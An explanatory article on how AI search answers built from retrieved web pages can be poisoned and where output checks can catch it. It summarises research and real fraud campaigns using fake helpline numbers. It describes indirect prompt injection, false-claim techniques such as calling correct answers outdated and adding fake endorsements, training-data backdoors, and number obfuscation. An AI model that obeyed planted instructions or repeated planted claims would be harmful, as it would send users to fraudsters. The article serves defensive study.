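# Checking AI answers built on web pages: output moderation and poisoned sources

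## How an answer is built from web pages, and where it can be checked

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a system fetches documents for a user's question and a language model writes its answer from them. Chatbots with a web search function work this way, and so do the AI summaries that some search engines print above their lists of links. The method lets a model answer questions about events later than its training data, and it lets the answer carry citations. It also means that strangers supply part of the material. Anyone who can publish a page, or add a comment to someone else's page, may be able to change the answers that other people get. The name for doing this on purpose is retrieval poisoning: planting or altering text that a system may retrieve, in order to change its answers without touching the model. (Training-data poisoning, by contrast, changes the trained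 model itself, through text that ends up in its training set.)

In an invented example, a traveller who needs to change a flight asks an AI search tool for the airline's telephone number. The tool retrieves five passages. A passage is any piece of a web page, from a search snippet to the full text, that the system places in the model's prompt. The airline's own contact page and a travel magazine both give the real number, which ends in 0142. A page about baggage rules gives no number. A comment in a travel forum and a listing in an online business directory give a number ending in 0199. A fraudster wrote both the comment and the listing, and answers calls to that number.

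### From the question to the screen

The system first has to turn the question into searches. Google's *Grounding with Google Search* documentation says that the Gemini model analyses the prompt, determines whether a search could improve the answer, and writes one or more queries. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation says that Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, such as prices, news or details of an organisation, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge such as mathematics. By these criteria, a request for a telephone number calls for a search. A single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more.

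Google's *AI features and your website* describes a "query fan-out", in which the system issues several related searches across subtopics and data sources for one question. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's Deep Search feature can issue dozens or hundreds of queries in the background. Each extra query returns another list of results that could include a planted page.

The retriever, the component that selects which passages the model will see, then ranks the candidates. Keyword matching scores a page by the words it shares with the query, usually with more weight on rare words. Embedding similarity scores a page by closeness of meaning, after an encoder has turned both texts into lists of numbers. In the notation of *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, an encoder E maps the query q and each document Dᵢ to vectors, and a function σ compares them:

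score(Dᵢ) = σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ))

σ is often the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring passages, the "top k", and in the traveller's case k is five. The formula doesn't measure whether a passage is true, so a forum comment that repeats the words "change flight phone number" may well outscore the airline's contact page, which is less likely to repeat them. Search engines on the open web also weigh other signals, but Google sets no extra technical requirements for its AI features. A page qualifies as a supporting link if it is in the index and eligible to appear in ordinary search with a snippet.

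Some systems filter the search results at this stage. With newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write and run code to do this, so that only relevant text reaches the prompt. The stated aims are relevance and lower token use, so a fraudulent telephone number could pass the filter when the user asks for a telephone number.

Next comes the prompt. It holds the question q, the retrieved passages R(q, D) from the collection D, and the operator's instructions P (the operator being whoever runs the system). The language model F conditions on all of them together:

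answer = F(q, R(q, D), P)

The passages can carry labels. Anthropic's *Search results* documentation describes a format in which each passage is a block with a source and a title, which the citation later repeats. The labels show where the text came from, but the text is still whatever the page's author wrote. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, draw trust boundaries at two steps: where outside documents enter the system, and where retrieved passages join the prompt. After the second step, the fraudster's sentences and the operator's instructions are in the same input. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), even one poisoned document can steer the answer, because the model's training leads it to rely on whatever the retriever returns.

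The model then drafts its answer, with citations. In Google's worked example, the question is who won the 2024 European football championship. The draft has two sentences, and the data returned with it link characters 0 to 56 to an Al Jazeera page and characters 57 to 124 to a UEFA page. A citation here is a record that links part of the answer to a web address. It does not establish that the page supports the sentence or that the page is correct.

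The answer shown on screen can contain more than the draft did. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* describes AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, as information "backed up by top web results" with links that support it. But Google's guide for site owners says that its models identify more supporting pages while generating the response, to show a wider set of links. A link beside the answer may therefore lead to a page that contributed nothing to the wording. An interface may also turn a telephone number into a button that dials it.

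### Four places for a check

Checks can be applied to the source, the retrieved passage, the drafted answer, or the displayed answer with its links. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for running RAG systems, also describes guardrails on the user's input and on the course of the dialogue. Those guardrails would catch little here because the traveller's question is innocent.

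A check at the source judges a site by its identity: its address, owner and record. Anthropic's tool offers a simple version, in which a developer lists either allowed or blocked domains. This stops a known bad site whatever it publishes, but it doesn't check what a page says in reply to a particular question. Domains are also a coarse unit when members of the public write the pages. Blocking the travel forum to keep out the fraudster's comment also removes every honest thread. Researchers have done little work on defences at this stage. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 64 papers mainly about attacks and 56 mainly about defences. Of the attacks, 42 begin by tampering with the stored knowledge before retrieval, while four of the defences protect it at that stage. These counts don't measure how often each attack occurs in practice.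 Still, the imbalance probably matters more for the open web than for a company archive, because an operator who searches the web has no control over what others publish there.

A check on a retrieved passage can use its full text, the query that retrieved it and the other passages for comparison. It can look for text addressed to an AI system and detect conflicts, such as two passages giving 0142 and two giving 0199. It runs before the text has influenced the model, but it cannot show whether a suspicious passage will affect the answer or whether a harmless-looking one will decide it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also point out that many filters expect poisoned passages to be anomalous or separable from the rest, whereas recent attacks use fluent text that fits its surroundings.

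A check on the drafted answer examines the text the user is about to read. The operator can give the checker the draft alone, the draft and the question, or both plus the passages and citations. A checker given only the draft cannot determine which page a sentence came from, or whether any page supports it. The checker can reject the draft or alter it, as the output guardrails in *RAGOps* do.

The displayed answer is the last point at which to check, and the only one that includes links added after the draft. A check here can follow each link or compare a telephone number with a register. It examines individual items such as these and is poorly placed to judge the prose around them. It also cannot catch later changes, for example if the owner of a linked page replaces its contents the next day.

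### Four kinds of bad result

Retrieved text can spoil an answer in several ways, and a check that works well for one of them can be useless for another.

One is a plain false claim. The forum comment might also say that the airline has abolished its fee for changing flights, and the answer might repeat this. That sentence would be polite, on topic and faithful to its source, so a check would need evidence about the airline's fees that does not come from the fraudster to catch it.

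A different failure occurs when the model obeys a hidden instruction. The directory listing might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for AI assistants to leave out every other number. If the model complies, this is indirect prompt injection, where the model treats text in a retrieved page as an instruction instead of as material to read. A checker can look for evidence of it by searching the passage for commands. The draft may show only an omission, which is hard to spot without the passages.

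A draft answer may also contain harmful content in the usual sense of content moderation, such as abuse, incitement, or directions for making a weapon. A checker can often recognise this from the draft alone, by comparing it with a written policy that describes such text.

The remaining kind is dangerous links and contact details. The text around them can be entirely accurate, and the harm occurs after the user leaves the answer and calls the number or opens the link. Recognising this kind requires finding out who is behind the number or link. The traveller's 0199 number is an example, and it is also a false claim because the answer presents it as the airline's. A check that recognises neither kind will miss the number even though it belongs to both.

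### The case for checking the draft, and its limit

An operator whose system answers from a fixed archive can inspect each document before adding it. Xu, Weytjens and colleagues list tests for quality, completeness, recency, consistency with other documents, and duplication, but concede that most such tests would cause unacceptable delays for outside sources consulted in real time. The open web is the extreme case, because nobody can read in advance everything it might supply, and a page that was clean last week can carry a new comment today.

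The better argument for checking the output is that the draft is the first point at which the question, the sources and the model's own behaviour have all had their effect, and some failures do not exist before then. Nouyep and colleagues cite an experiment by An, Zhang and Dredze in which retrieval increased unsafe outputs in 8 of 11 models, even when the documents were safe. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also conclude from that work that a safe model and safe documents can still produce an unsafe answer. A filter that checked only the passages could judge every one correctly and still miss the problem. A draft can also be fine when a source is bad. If the model ignores the forum comment and gives the traveller 0142, the draft needs no correction.

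Some evidence suggests that this stage has had less protection than it needs. In the catalogue that Nouyep and colleagues compiled from 43 publications, 12 risks concern the returned answer, and three of those have no documented mitigation: conflict between passages, covert advertising, and one form of denial of service. No other asset in the catalogue has a higher share of risks without a documented mitigation. A single person did the coding, and the gap may be smaller than it looks, because Xu, Zhang and colleagues describe passage filters that use conflict as a signal.

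The traveller's case shows the limit of output checking. Suppose the draft reads: "You can change your booking by calling the airline's service desk on the number ending in 0199, open 24 hours a day." A checker that has only this sentence can compare it only with what it learned in training. The sentence is not abusive, and it looks just like the sentence with the right number. The checker's training data might include the real number, but only by luck. The system searched the web because this kind of answer changes and a model should not supply it from memory. A checker built on a similar model has the same weakness on the same questions.

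Published results on language models as judges can hide this difficulty. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the standard protocol for evaluating question-answering systems, in which the judge receives a question q, a correct reference answer r and a candidate answer c, and returns a verdict v = LLM(q, r, c). A checker of live answers has q and c but not r, since an operator who had r could return it instead of checking c. So a judge's accuracy under that protocol doesn't show how well it would judge the traveller's answer.

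The natural substitute for r is the set of retrieved passages. The test then becomes whether the passages support the answer, which is called groundedness, rather than whether the answer is right, and the two can differ even without an attacker. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) evaluated a policy assistant for students, using GPT-5.4 as a judge that received the retrieved text and scored answers from 0 to 2. The study measured the judge's agreement with human raters by Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. κ was 0.400 for groundedness but 0.144 for correctness, only slightly above chance even though the judge had the source text. The judge's correctness scores were also too high, averaging 1.442 compared with 1.240 from the humans. The humans' average score for groundedness was 1.632, well above their average for correctness. This was one run of a small model on one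 narrow subject, so the exact values will not transfer.

Retrieval poisoning makes checking harder because the attacker has written part of the text that stands in for r. A checker with all five of the traveller's passages would find 0199 in two of them and could accurately report that the draft has support. But it would also find 0142 in two others. Counting pages would not help it choose between the numbers, so it would need some other reason to prefer the airline's own page to a forum comment.

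## How planted text is retrieved and then believed

The fraudster in the traveller's case has two problems to solve. The retriever has to pick the forum comment out of everything on the web about the airline, and the model then has to repeat the comment's number although other passages give a different one. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, treated these as separate conditions, built texts to meet both, and measured how often the result worked. Later researchers have mostly tried to get the same effect with fewer planted texts. ("Believed" is shorthand here. It means only that the model gives a passage's claim as its answer.)

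### Two conditions and a text in two parts

In their set-up the attacker chooses M questions and a false answer for each, and adds N texts per question to the collection. The attacker cannot read the rest of the collection, inspect the language model or send it queries. Write D for the original collection, Γ for all the planted texts, and tᵢ for the false answer to question qᵢ. The attacker wants to choose Γ so as to

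maximise (1/M) · Σᵢ 𝟏[ F(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = tᵢ ]

R and F are the retrieval step and the language model from the earlier formula, but the collection now includes the planted texts, and the formula omits the operator's unchanging instructions. The term 𝟏[…] is 1 if the answer is the attacker's and 0 if it isn't. The whole expression is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted.

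An attacker who can't see inside the model can't directly maximise how often it gives the chosen false answer, so Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a single planted text p. The retrieval condition is that p ranks among the top k passages for its question. The generation condition is that the model gives the false answer when p is the only passage in the prompt. The generation condition is a convenient substitute for what the attacker needs, because a real prompt usually contains other passages, and a text that works alone may fail next to four that weren't planted.

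The conditions can also conflict. A text identical to the question scores very high for similarity but contains no answer, while a persuasive paragraph may rank too low for the model to read it. So p has two parts joined end to end, p = S ⊕ I. The part I is a short passage, written by GPT-4 and about 30 words long in most of the experiments, that presents the false answer as fact. The part S helps p get retrieved. An attacker who knows the retriever's parameters can tune S to raise the similarity score, and one who doesn't can use the question itself as S.

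The table gives results for Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, with five planted texts per question, five retrieved passages and Google's PaLM 2 as the model.

| Content of each planted text | Planted share of the five retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The supporting passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
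| The question and the supporting passage | 96% | 97% |

The supporting passage alone reached 69%, without any text added to help the retriever. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, it reached 100%, one point above the two-part text. Someone who posts a fluent falsehood on the right subject may therefore have already done most of what the attack requires, without knowing how retrievers score text.

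### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues targeted 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three databases. Natural Questions (2.7 million texts) and HotpotQA (5.2 million) use text from Wikipedia, while MS MARCO (8.8 million) uses text from web pages that Microsoft collected with its Bing search engine. Without an attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly. With five planted texts per question and no access to the retriever, the attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions across eight models, including GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. Access to the retriever's parameters often raised the success rate slightly but sometimes lowered it.

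An attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output, even if the output mentioned it only to reject it. The researchers therefore read the outputs of five models on Natural Questions and counted the successes by hand. For the attacker without access to the retriever, their counts were within five points of the automatic ones.

The attack was easier than the ratio of five planted passages to millions suggests, because the model reads only the five passages retrieved for each question. On Natural Questions, nearly all of these were planted, so for most questions the model had no honest passage to compare them with. When the retriever returned 50 passages, about a tenth of them planted, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. That is still high for a tenth of the evidence, but the drop suggests that the attacker's share of the prompt matters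 far more than the share of the collection. Success stayed between 94% and 100% with a larger collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, which also supports this.

More elaborate systems did somewhat better. An agent that searched in several steps gave the attacker's answer to 72%, 58% and 52% of the questions from the three sets. Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess the relevance of retrieved text before using it, still gave it for 73% to 87% of questions, which isn't surprising because the planted texts are relevant.

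The damage is also narrow, so an operator who monitors overall accuracy would probably not notice it. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. When the attacker had no access to the retriever, the planted texts influenced retrieval for 0.3% of these questions and changed none of the answers.

They also tried four simple defences:

- Rewording the question before the search lowered success from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The planted text resembles the question in meaning, and a paraphrase keeps the meaning.
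- A perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable, could catch most planted texts only by rejecting a large share of clean ones as well. GPT-4's prose isn't improbable.
- Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because GPT-4 had worded each text differently.
- Retrieving more passages helped most, as with the 50 on HotpotQA, but it makes every answer more expensive, and an attacker can respond by planting more.

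### One text instead of five

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker can plant five texts per question. They checked 50 Natural Questions queries and found that most had fewer than three passages supporting the correct answer in the top five. Five planted texts easily outnumber those passages, but they are harder to place and easier to spot than a single text. With only one planted text, the version of PoisonedRAG that needs no access to the retriever succeeded on 52% to 83% of questions in their tests.

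Their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded 84% to 98% of the time with one text, on the same three question sets and four OpenAI models. The text discredits the honest passages instead of trying to outnumber them. It describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by newer information, which gives the model a reason to dismiss the correct answer even if four other passages support it. The success rate stayed similar as the number of retrieved passages rose from 5 to 30. Under a defence that expands the correct knowledge available to the model, the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text fell from 69% to 14% on Natural Questions, while the two versions of CorruptRAG still succeeded 80% and 81% of the time. The attacker needs to know the correct answer to write such a text, but can usually get it by asking the system.

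*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, using a single document with a chain of evidence that covers every element of the question and the relations between them, plus a recently dated endorsement from a suitable institution. The average success rate across six models was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. Combining the chain of evidence with the endorsement works much better than using either alone. For GPT-4o on MS MARCO, the chain alone succeeded 54% of the time, the endorsement alone 47%, and both together 84%.

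The attack works almost as well when questions are paraphrased. But when Chang and colleagues put three rounds of related dialogue before the question, its success rate with GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA fell from 90% to 61%. They suspect that the dialogue supplied some evidence for the correct answer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) tests another one-document attack on four retrievers and four models.

### One edited page in a list of recommendations

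These experiments used fixed archives and questions with one right answer. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested current models with live web pages and questions such as which five restaurants in a city are best. They had Anthropic's tools search the web and fetch the pages, then edited their stored copy of one page to try to move a real business to first place. They gave the whole set back to the model as search results, keeping the sources and their order the same so they could trace a change in the recommendations to the edit.

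An automated attacker had up to 20 attempts per technique and saw the model's answer after each. It got the business ranked first in 62 of 124 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. With the unedited pages, the business never came first in 160 runs and did not make the list in seven of the eight combinations of question and model, so the attacker's success was not chance. Only 12 trials succeeded at the first attempt, but an attacker can test edits on stored copies, as Caville and colleagues did, and publish only the version that works. When they replayed the 62 successful edits in new sessions, the business came first in 94% of runs with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet.

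In one trial, the way an operator promoted a business on its own page affected both the business's ranking and whether the model treated the claims as fact. General praise earned the business an honourable mention. Specific figures, styled like the review statistics the model had cited for rivals, then raised it to second place, where the answer described it as a business that "markets itself as" top-rated. Repeating a badge across many links made it drop off the list. Using the badge more selectively brought it to first place, and the answer presented the invented ranking as fact, without attributing it to the operator.

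The trials cover only four questions and two models from one company, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would. They also test only the generation condition, because the edited page was always among the sources.

### What the attacker must still be able to write

In all of this later work, the attacker still needs write access to put at least one text where the system retrieves its sources. Zhang and colleagues point to sources that the public can edit, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Caville and colleagues assume a business that edits its own site, a list under the attacker's control, or a page that accepts contributions. A Cornell study attacked deep-research agents through user-generated content, meaning pages that the public can write to.

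Zou and colleagues support their assumption with an estimate by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. That estimate is for periodic copies of Wikipedia, which preserve a bad edit even if a volunteer reverts it an hour later, so it applies better to an archive built from such a copy than to a chatbot that fetches the live article.

In the archive experiments, the researchers also insert the planted text directly into the index, as a passage of its own. A web page has to get through a commercial search engine first, then through reranking and whatever extraction the tool applies. Caville and colleagues cite recent work in which attacks that succeed on text handed straight to the model fail to reach it through this process. The exposure rate, which is the share of runs in which the system retrieves the poisoned text and shows it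 to the model, therefore has to enter the calculation:

attack success rate = exposure rate × success rate among exposed runs

Suppose a live search returns the edited page for one user in ten, and the edit works in 80% of the runs that retrieve the page. The edit would then change 8% of answers, assuming the system never gives the false answer without retrieving the planted text. If thousands of people ask for a telephone number, that could give hundreds of them a false one.

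### Instructions as a second route

The instruction in the traveller's directory listing, which tells AI assistants to leave out every other number, works differently from a false claim. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues called this method indirect prompt injection in their 2023 paper, *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They placed instructions in material that an application would later read, and showed that Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications built on GPT-4 could follow them even though the user had typed nothing harmful. The page's text and the operator's instructions are in the same prompt, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

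Developers have since trained models to resist such instructions, but official statements have become more cautious about whether the problem can be fully solved. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, and the agency warned that prompt injection may never be prevented as completely. It advised developers to limit what a misled system can do. The same month, OpenAI wrote about its Atlas browser that prompt injection was unlikely to ever be fully solved, and likened it to scams aimed at people.

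Still, an instruction gives a detector something to look for. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to screen retrieved texts on Natural Questions. It caught 95% of texts with an injected instruction and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, and the injection's success rate dropped to 6%. Against CorruptRAG, the same kind of screening flagged only 10% of the planted texts but 20% of the clean ones, and the attack still succeeded on more than 90% of questions. Telling the model to disregard instructions in the passages lowered the injection's success rate from 78% to 63% but barely changed CorruptRAG's.

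A sentence that gives a wrong number, or calls an older number obsolete, contains no instruction to the model. It has the same form as the accurate sentences around it, and a model that refused to use sentences of that form couldn't answer from web pages. So even a perfect solution to prompt injection wouldn't stop models from believing planted false claims.

False claims may also work better than planted instructions against current models. In the trials where Caville and colleagues used their full set of techniques, visible ranking claims and invented lists put the business first in 10 of 12 cases, while visible instructions did so in 2 of 12. Sonnet sometimes flagged an instruction as planted and named the page it came from, but it did not consistently flag claims in this way.

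### Why the answer follows the planted text

Relevance to the question is the best-supported explanation. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein collected contentious yes-or-no questions with real web pages on both sides, and recorded which page the model's answer agreed with. The answer tended to agree with pages closely tied to the wording of the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which matter to human readers, made little difference. Planted text has an advantage because its author writes it for one question, whereas an airline's contact page has many purposes.

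Chang and colleagues found that endorsements from institutions made their false documents far more effective. They took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly from memory and mixed altered documents with authentic ones. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the false answer.

| Share of documents that were correct | Plain false documents | False documents with endorsement and date |
|---|---|---|
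| 50% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| 67% | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| 75% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

But the added text doesn't only cite an authority. The attacker's model writes it from the features of the question and the false answer together, so it also makes the document more relevant and may repeat the answer. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from the institution's name. Wan and colleagues varied style and relevance separately, so their result is better evidence on that point, though they tested contentious questions and older models.

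The middle column shows that plain false documents lost nearly all their influence as correct documents became the majority. Zou and colleagues likewise found that attacks succeeded more often as planted texts took up more of the five places. An attacker therefore does best on questions that few other pages address, such as those about the opening hours of a small clinic or a product released yesterday. Each of the traveller's two numbers appears in two passages, which corresponds to the table's first row. The model will probably do worse than 17.9% suggests, because it has no remembered telephone number to compare with the false one.

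A claim to be more recent is harder to resist without giving up something useful. A model that always preferred the older number would give the wrong one to every customer of an airline that had really moved its call centre. CorruptRAG exploits this. Zhang and colleagues removed words such as "latest" and "outdated" from its text one at a time, and the attack still worked, so the model seems to respond to the general claim of an update, and a filter for particular words wouldn't help much.

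Fluency matters less than one might expect. In tests by Zou, Zhang and their colleagues, texts optimised from random characters almost always ranked in the top five but succeeded on only 1% to 10% of questions. Such texts make no claim, so this doesn't show that good prose is more convincing than clumsy prose. Fluency clearly does help a text get past filters. The documents of Chang and colleagues had an average perplexity of 33.4, against 381.1 for an earlier attack that relied on instructions.

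Finally, structure helps true evidence as well as false evidence. When Chang and colleagues rewrote correct documents as complete chains of evidence and put them in a prompt with an equal number of false documents, average accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.1%. Honest publishers can also structure their pages this way, and many now try to.

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing web content so that AI answer systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or repeat it. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 conference paper of the same name. They assembled 10,000 queries, rewrote one source page at a time in nine ways, and measured how much of the answer came from that page and how early that material appeared. Adding quotations, statistics and citations raised this visibility by up to about 40%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old search-engine tactic, did little.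 Pages low in the search results gained most, so GEO can help fraudsters as well as small honest sites.

Their measure counts words and positions, so an invented statistic could score as well as a real one. Wan and colleagues used a yes-or-no test, which may explain why citations helped in one study and not in the other. A page can supply more of an answer's wording without deciding its verdict. The gains may also shrink as more pages are optimised. Caville and colleagues cite a later benchmark in which one optimised page's advantage did not necessarily last once several competitors optimised theirs.

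### Text that ends up in training data

A planted page can also reach a model through its training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, first released by Carlini and colleagues in 2023, describes two ways this can happen. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content later. If a listed domain expires, somebody else can buy it and serve new content to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of two large image datasets. The second way exploits the periodic copies of Wikipedia that many training sets include. An attacker who can predict when an article will be copied can edit it just beforehand, so that the copy preserves the edit even though volunteers soon remove it from the site.

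In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. The team trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had often expressed the amount needed as a percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

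The effect was a narrow backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared in its input. The team did not know whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The result doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a model give a false number to anyone who asks for the airline's telephone number.

The two kinds of poisoning differ in when they take effect and how long they last. A page can alter retrieved answers as soon as a search tool finds it, but only until it disappears or loses its rank. Text planted for training has no effect until a developer has collected it, kept it through filtering, and trained and released a model, which may take many months. After that, removing the page does not undo the effect. A checker also has no passage in the prompt to examine, and the user has no citation to follow.

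The repairs differ just as much. An operator who finds the fraudster's comment can block that page, which keeps the comment out of the next answer unless there are copies elsewhere. A developer who suspects that the training data was poisoned has to find the planted documents in a vast collection and then retrain or correct the model. If the model's weights are public, people will keep running copies they have already downloaded.

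## What has happened on the open web

The laboratory figures don't show how often a planted page gets past a commercial search engine. Evidence from live systems, which do include the search engine, comes from reporters, marketers, security companies and a few academics. It is less controlled than the laboratory work, and many of the people who gathered it have something to sell.

A false answer drawn from a web page isn't by itself evidence that somebody planted it. In 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews, a user asked how to stop the cheese sliding off a homemade pizza, and the answer recommended glue. The advice matched a joke that someone had posted on Reddit about a decade earlier. Another answer, which came from the satirical site The Onion, recommended eating at least one small rock a day and credited geologists at Berkeley. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who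 achieved hot dog eating glory*, an interview with the reporter Thomas Germain, mentions both answers. Neither joke's writer wanted to mislead a search tool. Each page happened to match an odd question, and the model repeated the joke as advice.

### Invented facts on subjects nobody else covers

In February 2026 Germain planted a false claim by publishing an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at competitive hot-dog eating, with himself first. He invented a South Dakota championship and some of the contestants, and added real colleagues who had agreed to take part in the joke. The article took him 20 minutes to write. Within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking as fact, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

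He also wrote an article about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. During the Scientific American interview, the host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched Google for the subject, and the AI Overview described a nonexistent Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who used hoops to direct traffic. This was only one search, but Pierre-Louis had not planted the page, and few of these tests have been confirmed by someone who hadn't.

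Almost nothing had been written about either subject before Germain's pages. Google's search data for the hot-dog topic is a flat line, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, so his page had almost no competition. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival ranking with herself at the top, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He thinks the main reason is that several blog posts and his own BBC article had repeated his claim by then, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, publishing a correction can make a false claim more likely to be retrieved, because the correction is another page that matches the question, though one failed attempt isn't enough to establish this.

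Deana Burke, a marketer and writer, bought a domain, put up a three-page website for Morrowen, a deodorant brand that doesn't exist, published one article about it on the newsletter platform Substack, and left the project alone for 30 days. Dataiads, a marketing company, says the project took eleven dollars and an hour of work. *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf*, an article on the site it-daily, gives the most detailed results. Three weeks after the launch, ChatGPT with web search switched on put Morrowen first in all four answers to questions about skin irritation from baking soda and magnesium, once ahead of a real brand with clinical studies behind it.

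In the same test, the planted page got Morrowen recommended only for questions about the one narrow complaint it targeted. *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* reports that the brand did not appear in answers to 13 more general queries, such as those asking for "the best" deodorant. It also did not appear when Burke switched web search off, which suggests that ChatGPT was repeating a retrieved page and had not learned the brand in training. Claude and Gemini never named it, although MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026), a short summary of a report in the business magazine Inc., reports that unnamed "other LLMs" also recommended the brand.

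In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (2025), Mateusz Makosiewicz of Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, describes a longer test. He invented a maker of luxury paperweights, spread three false stories about it, and watched AI tools for two months. Almost all the tools used the false material. One story was a fake question-and-answer session on Reddit, with an invented founder, a workshop in Seattle and a pricing error that had cut a $36,000 paperweight to $199 for 36 hours. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Perplexity and Grok repeated such details most freely. PPC Land also reports that one planted source gained credibility by debunking some of the earlier lies before adding its own. CorruptRAG uses a similar tactic in the laboratory.

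Makosiewicz concludes that the most detailed story wins even when it is false. His test supports this only for subjects with little or no competing reliable information. An established company has years of press coverage, customer reviews and its own pages, and a fake Reddit session would have to outrank at least some of them.

Medical examples are more worrying, though the published details are thinner. Researchers invented a disease called bixonimania to see whether AI systems would recognise it as fake. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said excessive exposure to blue light caused it. The wording of these answers suggests that the questions named the disease. Such a question can only match pages about the invention, which made the researchers' pages very easy to find. A patient who described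 sore eyes in ordinary words might never have reached them. Germain found a case that didn't depend on an invented name, in which AI answers about a real medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online. Anyone thinking of buying the product might ask about it.

### Fraudulent telephone numbers and shops

In the traveller's case, the attacker wants the victim to call a phone number, and people have already lost money this way. Alex Rivlin, a real estate broker in Las Vegas, was trying to book a shuttle for a European cruise when Google's AI Overviews gave him a fraudster's number. Fraudulent charges appeared on his credit card within 24 hours. Jacobs reports in *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* that scammers have published fake helpline numbers for years, and that AI summaries have extended the scheme's reach.

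In December 2025 the security company Aurascape (2025) described what it believed to be the first systematic campaign of this kind. The attackers placed false phone numbers for airline reservations on compromised government and university sites and on popular blogs, among other places. Gizmodo reported that systems including Perplexity and AI Overviews gave users these numbers.

In September 2026 three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, reported a larger campaign, which they call Dark Sourcery. Simon is vice-president of research at Vigilance Security, the company behind the report. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reports that their detection system found active attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Emirates, Airbnb, TripAdvisor, Chase and Citi. Thousands of new posts a day appear on government and university sites and on social networks.

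The attackers' method combines several things that the laboratory work found effective:

- They put the same kind of false contact details on trusted institutional sites and on forums, social networks and reviews. Simon's explanation, in ilSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*, is that AI systems use such signals to judge relevance and reliability.
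- They optimise the posts with GEO techniques.
- They write telephone numbers with emojis and special Unicode characters. A filter that searches for ordinary digits may miss such a number, while the model can still read it.
- They benefit from copies. When a site removes a post, archived versions can go on supplying the number.

The government and university addresses are a problem for anyone trying to keep fraud out by trusting respectable domains. A citation to a post on a university's site shows the university's address, even though the university didn't write the post.

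The researchers rang some of the numbers. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the people who answered offered to help with a flight booking or a bank account, and could then ask for card details. Globes describes call centres that provide the requested service but charge far more than the official price. These calls are valuable evidence because they connect the planted text with a fraud, and a wrong number in an answer isn't enough to show that connection.

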